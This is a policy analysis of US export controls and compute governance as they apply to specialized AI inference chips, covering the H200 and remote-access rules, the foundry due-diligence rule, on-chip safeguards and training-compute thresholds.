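The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation on January 15. The bureau now reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case, instead of under a presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips below the limits.

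The rule sets a maximum memory bandwidth for chips to qualify for the easier treatment. Fast memory does not make a chip below the 3A090 thresholds controlled under this rule. The definition of memory bandwidth also covers only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, and not SRAM. Groq's first chip has no DRAM, so its bandwidth would count as zero, even though it reads its own memory many times faster than an H200 reads HBM.

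Etched's 2026 design raises a similar problem because it pools SRAM across many chips over a fast network. A license applicant must report interconnect bandwidth to the bureau, but the rule sets no limit on it. A reviewer could still refuse the license after seeing the figure.

Etched's chips probably don't qualify for export to China under the January rule anyway. According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, and Etched delivered its first rack six months later. The volume cap would also limit Etched, because a company's exports of a chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

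Every seller must also meet other conditions. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. For each shipment, an independent US laboratory must test samples in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. The exporter must also list remote users from China and six other countries, and keep military users from getting access.

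### Whether to sell inference chips to China

Supporters of tight controls argue that inference has become as important as training. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and other former officials and policy experts made this case in July 2025 when they urged the Commerce Department to block the H20. A country with more inference chips can run more agents and let its models reason for longer. Inference is also part of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the successful ones. Generating those attempts is mostly decode. On this view, TPP is a misleading measure of a sale, because 100,000 H20s have the arithmetic of about 15,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 119,000.

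Supporters of sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reply that under a ban Chinese companies buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, whose revenue then pays for better designs and software. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 decision in 2025 partly by arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Supporters of controls say that manufacturing limits Chinese chipmakers more than money does, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing many Chinese ones. Supporters of sales point out that the H20 and H200 are behind Nvidia's best products, and argue that a modest lead in sales today is worth more than a delay that pushes China to build a complete rival industry.

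The sales record is short, but it shows that Chinese demand for the H20 was real. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before and as the license requirement took effect. It sold about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after Washington had relented. Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition. In late February 2026, six weeks after the H200 rule, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

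These figures weaken the claim that allowing sales would keep the Chinese market for American companies, because Beijing was willing to reserve it for domestic chipmakers regardless. They provide less evidence about whether the controls work. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by Introl, says data suggest that controls have widened the gap in AI computing between the two countries. That supports the controls only if the gap would have been smaller with sales. Introl also sells data center services and is not a neutral analyst of trade policy.

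The dependence argument also seems weaker for specialized chips than for GPUs. Developers depend on Nvidia because of years of software written for its GPUs. A chip that runs standard model code through a compiler, as Etched planned for Sohu, would be easier to replace with a Huawei chip later. Selling it would still take revenue from Huawei, but would create little lasting dependence.

### Chips in other countries' data centers

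Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips that US export controls barred it from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export controls do not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

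Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates. (Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) A Chinese firm therefore needed a license for chips in its own Malaysian data center, but a Malaysian company renting the same chips to that firm did not.

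The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that difference. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Data centers that already supply that much have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue.

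Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. The threshold applies to linked data centers as well as single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across connected buildings. The rule also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, in which case its owner or operator must get a license.

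Specialized chips fall under the rule if they meet the 3A090 thresholds, because it applies by control-list entry and not by maker. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or H200s, or 154 Sohus. The same allowance buys very different amounts of work:

| Workload on 12 million TPP of chips (Llama 3 70B, 8-bit) | H200s | Sohus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 tokens in, 128 out: output tokens per second | 410,000 | 570,000 |
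| 32,768-token context, decode only: output tokens per second | 630,000 | 130,000 |

These figures scale up the per-server rates calculated earlier for the two chips. Sohu does better on short prompts because TPP measures peak speed and Etched claimed higher utilization. For long-context decode, an operator staying under the limit would do nearly five times better with H200s. A chip with the H20's specifications would do better still, since it falls below the 3A090 thresholds and apparently would not count toward the total.

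The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products to show online shoppers. Sohu could not run recommendation models, so it would not have qualified, but Etched's newer hardware might.

The bureau also added a license requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Under this provision, Etched could therefore supply an American cloud company's site in Malaysia without a license, but would need one to supply a Malaysian company's site.

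### Renting chips and buying tokens

A Chinese company that rents a chip can load its own model, train it, and keep the resulting weights. A company that buys tokens sends prompts to someone else's model and gets only the output. It is unclear whether the November rule treats these two services alike.

The bureau's wording is broad enough to cover some token sales. It refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company, and the bureau cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control. If an operator set aside 800 H100s to answer one Chinese customer's prompts, the operator would find it hard to argue that it was not supplying computing power for that customer.

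Other evidence favors a narrower reading. The rule's summary mentions data centers that supply compute but does not mention tokens. According to Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download the code, and the new rule does not entirely overturn that position. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, describes the rule's target as "remote computing arrangements" that get around limits on physical shipments. The January H200 rule was more explicit. It requires the exporter to verify that cloud operators and their users will not give military users remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the exported chips. That wording would cover a model sold by the token.

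Applying a TPP threshold to tokens would also be awkward. A rented chip has a fixed TPP, but a token seller serves many customers in one batch, and the computing each token requires varies with the model and the length of the prompt. With short prompts and 65% utilization, chips totaling 12 million TPP could process about 7 million Llama 3 70B tokens per second, including input tokens, or 18 trillion a month. Meta's employees used more than three times as many in one month. A large Chinese customer could plausibly exceed the threshold, at least with a model of that size, but a small customer would fall far below it.

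For now, the sellers' own policies may matter more. Anthropic, for example, has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies and the US government are restricting methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. A specialized chip that made tokens much cheaper would make sellers' policies more important, because a Chinese company could get more from an API account without renting a chip.

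### Legislation in Congress

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as "an important step". The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl. That bill would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The November rule regulates cloud services indirectly, by licensing the hardware according to who will use it, and a later administration could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

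In December 2025, congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The January rule's supply certification is a milder version of that requirement. As of early December 2026, lawmakers were again considering stricter chip controls in the defense bill and seeking Trump's approval.

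## Whether regulators can still track AI chips through Nvidia and TSMC

Export controls are the best-known use of compute governance, the idea that governments can monitor or limit AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model almost for free, but a chip is a physical object with a limited capacity. They argue that computing power is detectable, because large AI systems need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity; excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it; and quantifiable, because chips have measurable specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, TSMC made most of the world's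 advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC relies on.

### Detecting, excluding and measuring inference chips

Regulators can find a large data center by its size and power use. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. If a chip produced ten times as many tokens per watt as a GPU, a 10-megawatt data center could produce as many tokens as a 100-megawatt one filled with GPUs, and regulators would have far more buildings of that size to watch. Etched has not shown that its chips are that efficient.

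Specialization also makes part of the regulator's job easier, because any work on a chip that runs only AI models must be AI. A GPU cluster might be forecasting the weather, and power use alone cannot distinguish that from AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Classifiers that also use signals such as network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though they would probably need retraining for each new chip design. Even with an AI-only chip, the regulator would not know whose model is running or for what purpose.

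Denying someone specialized chips is no harder than denying them GPUs. The bigger difficulty, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, is that anyone with a model's weights can run copies on a few chips. Taalas's chips are a partial exception. Each runs only the base model built into its circuits, so counting the chips would show how many copies of the model they could run. But if that model turned out to be dangerous, replacing it would require removing the hardware.

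Specialized inference chips disrupt measurement more than any other part of chip tracking. Total processing performance, the standard US measure, is a good indicator of a chip's prefill performance but a poor one of its decode performance. Sastry and colleagues list memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed among the specifications that regulators can measure, so a chip registry could record those too. For Etched's racks and Groq's chips, it would also need to record the size and speed of the SRAM.

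### Many designers and few factories

Nvidia's 90% share was of GPUs only and excluded the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Including those chips, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Google's share may have grown since, given Broadcom's large TPU shipments in the third quarter. Etched's share is negligible so far.

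A regulator that watched only Nvidia would already miss more than a third of the total, and startups account for little of that gap. Each new designer adds a company that regulators must register, inspect and persuade. A small designer may have no export compliance staff, and it may fail and leave nobody responsible for its chips. New designers do not always stay independent, though. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

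Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than chip design. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Etched. Etched has unusually close links to its suppliers. In one post, it disclosed a strategic investment from VentureTech Alliance, a venture fund affiliated with TSMC, and described deepening its partnership with TSMC. SK Hynix, another Etched investor, is one of only three large makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Etched is in some ways easier for regulators to monitor than Google, because it cannot ship a rack without the help of two companies they already know well.

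SRAM-only chips reduce this dependence somewhat because they need no HBM and can be made outside TSMC. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip, and Groq chose Samsung for the next generation. That still gives regulators only two more foundries to watch.

### The foundry rule

The US government already uses the foundries to check on designers. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, although US rules had cut Huawei off since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered the dies as its own products. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) puts the order at roughly $500 million of wafers and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies. (These figures are consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer and 60 good dies per wafer, $500 million buys 3 million dies.)

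The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was the response. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes at the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer is a controlled data center chip, whatever the customer says. It then needs a license to send the chip anywhere, or a license exception, unless someone the bureau trusts can vouch for it:

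| Who vouches | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| The designer | The bureau has approved it, or it holds temporary "authorized" status |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| A packaging company on the bureau's list | It packages the chip and attests to the same limit |

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The bureau chose transistor counts because a foundry can check them, while performance is hard to infer from a design file. The count is only a rough guide to performance. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,800, so a chip with 30 billion transistors and the same ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the 4,800 control threshold. Groq's first chip has about 27 billion transistors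 and a TPP of 6,000.

Etched's chips contain HBM and very probably exceed 30 billion transistors, so Etched depends on its status as a designer. The bureau's original list of 33 approved designers includes Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Cerebras, but not Etched or Groq, though the bureau may have added companies since. As an American company, Etched should at least qualify for authorized status.

An authorized designer has to give its foundry a contact, an address and a completed vetting form. The form covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it or its partners appear on US screening lists, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Every quarter the foundry sends this information to the bureau, along with the names and quantities of the controlled chips it sold to the designer.

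To win approval, the designer must apply to the bureau and disclose its ownership and record-keeping. A committee of government agencies then weighs its compliance history, its relationships with foreign companies and its ability to prevent diversion. For the original list, the committee also considered whether a company had long bought advanced chips. It plans to apply the same factors to newcomers, but a startup has little history of compliance or of buying advanced chips.

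The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for authorized status from April 13 to December 31. After that, only applicants can be authorized, for just 180 days. A designer that applied on the last day would keep its status until late June 2027. If the committee had not decided by then, the designer's foundry might need a license to deliver its chips.

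For a while it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. It relied on a worldwide license requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House Select Committee on China warned that foundries could take this to mean the foundry rule had ended too, though it believed TSMC and others were still complying. The November 2026 remote-access rule settled the question. According to Morrison Foerster, it rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry rule in a stricter form, and public comments are open until January 19, 2027.

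The rules are stricter about where designers are located. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, that the two packaging routes are now closed to designers with a base or parent company in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Small designers had been the main users of these routes. A Singaporean rival to Etched would now need the bureau's approval or authorized status even for a modest chip.

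The rule requires foundries to report on authorized designers but not on approved ones, so the bureau gets regular chip counts for newcomers and stops getting them once it approves the company. The reports would show how many chips TSMC made for Etched, but not which data centers bought the racks. Tracking chips to their buyers would require something like the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

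### Inference chips without TSMC

Foundries that do not cooperate with Washington, such as China's SMIC, do not send such reports. If China can make enough inference chips at home, regulators will learn less and less about the world's supply of AI chips by watching TSMC.

The Sophgo affair suggests that SMIC could not supply the dies Huawei needed in volume as of 2024, since Huawei is unlikely to have gone to such trouble otherwise. The evidence since then is thinner. In September 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next Ascend chip for 2026, one for prefill and recommendation models and one for decode and training. Both were to perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000, about half the H100's. The prefill version was to have 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The decode version was to have 4, the same as Nvidia's H20, so it could generate text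 for one user about as fast as the H20.

These Huawei chips are usable for inference, but it is unclear how many the company can make. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's output more than processor dies would. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, and Huawei said it would use memory of its own design. There is no reliable public count of how much of Huawei's memory exists.

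Specialization could help a country in this position to economize, but most of the methods use more of something else that it lacks:

- **SRAM-only chips** need no HBM, and GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on an old 14-nanometer process that SMIC can roughly match. But one copy of Llama 3 70B takes more than 300 of those chips, each nearly the size of an H100 die. SMIC would probably have to make them on some of the same equipment it needs for Ascend processors.
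- **Low-voltage chips** like Etched's save electricity by using more silicon. China has plenty of electricity and too few advanced wafers, so this is the wrong trade.
- **Chips with built-in weights** look more promising. Taalas made its first chip, which holds 8 billion parameters, on a 6-nanometer process only slightly ahead of SMIC's 7-nanometer one. If capacity scales in proportion, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would take about 84 such chips, plus memory for the KV cache. Each new base model would need new silicon.

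Splitting prefill from decode, as Huawei plans, may be the most useful form of specialization for China, because it saves fast memory for decode, which needs it. China would still need a large supply of advanced wafers and HBM, but specialization could let it serve many more users than one would expect from its number of H100-class chips.

### Safeguards built into chips

If regulators cannot track every chip from the outside, chips could be built to report their location or to run only with permission. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement "highly speculative", and some proposals are much closer to use than others.

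Location verification is the simplest method. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. This can show that a chip sold to Texas is not in Shanghai, but it may not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, and it does not show what the chip is running. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional location software for its customers. Nvidia could build on security features already in its GPUs, whereas a small designer would have to include a protected key in its first chip or wait for the next one.

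Licensing would go further by giving the chip an allowance of computation that shrinks with use, and stopping or slowing the chip when the allowance runs out. One proposal that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published how much these checks would slow the chip down. The delay could matter a great deal for Etched, because its pooled memory depends on a very fast network.

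Ansari reports an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Work that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034, by which time manufacturing may be less concentrated. Ansari sees this as the main constraint because the plan depends on a few foundries and designers being able to put the mechanism into nearly every chip.

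The extra transistors would be a minor burden for a small designer, but the engineering would be a larger one because its cost would be spread over fewer chips. If the security work cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would add $4 per chip for a company selling 5 million chips and $2,000 per chip for one selling 10,000. Open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would reduce this cost. The designer would also have to issue licenses for as long as customers used the chips. If it went bankrupt, working racks could shut down, so someone else would have to be able to take over the licensing.

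Sastry and colleagues also discuss a cap on networking. Chips in an approved group could communicate at full speed, but their links to chips outside it would be too slow for a large training cluster. Limiting the group by number of chips would affect specialized hardware very unevenly. A group of 64 H200s can run almost any current model, while 64 of Groq's first chips cannot hold even Llama 3 70B. Regulators would have to cap the group's arithmetic speed or memory instead.

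### Rules based on training compute

Many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari notes that such rules rely on developers to report their own figures.

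Better algorithms weaken these thresholds because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Ansari counts such efficiency gains among the main threats to compute governance. Growth in training runs has the opposite effect, bringing more models over the thresholds, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. Models between the current threshold and 10^26 would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

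The thresholds also ignore how widely a model runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the EU threshold. Running it takes 140 billion operations per token, so 45 trillion tokens of use match the whole training run. Meta's own employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month (with various models). Cheap inference chips could multiply a model's use many times over without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

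Reinforcement learning includes inference as part of training. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share of chip time is much larger, because generating tokens one at a time leaves most of a chip's multipliers idle. If chips run at 5% utilization during generation and 40% during learning, generation takes about 73% of the chip time. Inference chips that can load each new version of the model, as Etched's can but Taalas's cannot, could handle generation while GPUs update the weights.

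Using inference chips to generate training data need not be a legal loophole. The EU act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward the training compute total, and California's law counts reinforcement learning. But the total is hard to check because, from the outside, a rack generating attempts for training looks much like a rack answering customers.

### Whether inference chips deserve lighter rules

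US chip controls have no exemption for inference-only chips. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems covers a use, not a kind of chip. The networking cap comes closest to a lenient policy, since it would let countries buy chips to run AI but prevent them from training large models.

The argument for leniency toward chips that cannot train frontier models is that creating a new, more capable model is the most dangerous step. These chips give buyers the benefits of AI at a lower risk, and selling them leaves less of the market to Huawei. Regulators could then concentrate on the smaller number of clusters that can train frontier models. Sastry and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that governments must regulate development because they cannot find every deployment.

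But running a model at scale is also a source of power. A government with a stolen or openly published model needs only inference chips to operate millions of agents for hacking or surveillance. The same chips can generate most of the data for reinforcement learning. An exemption for specialized chips could also become outdated quickly. In two years, Etched went from a transformer-only chip to one that it says runs any model, so a regulator that had exempted the first design would have had to reconsider.

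Leniency seems easier to justify for small clusters than for large ones. A few racks in a hospital or a trading firm add little to anyone's ability to train a model or run millions of agents. A 100-megawatt site full of inference chips could do a great deal of both, and there seems to be little reason for a regulator to treat it more leniently than a GPU site of the same size. Chips with a known, modest model built into their circuits are probably the safest candidates for an exemption, because their owners cannot load a more capable one.
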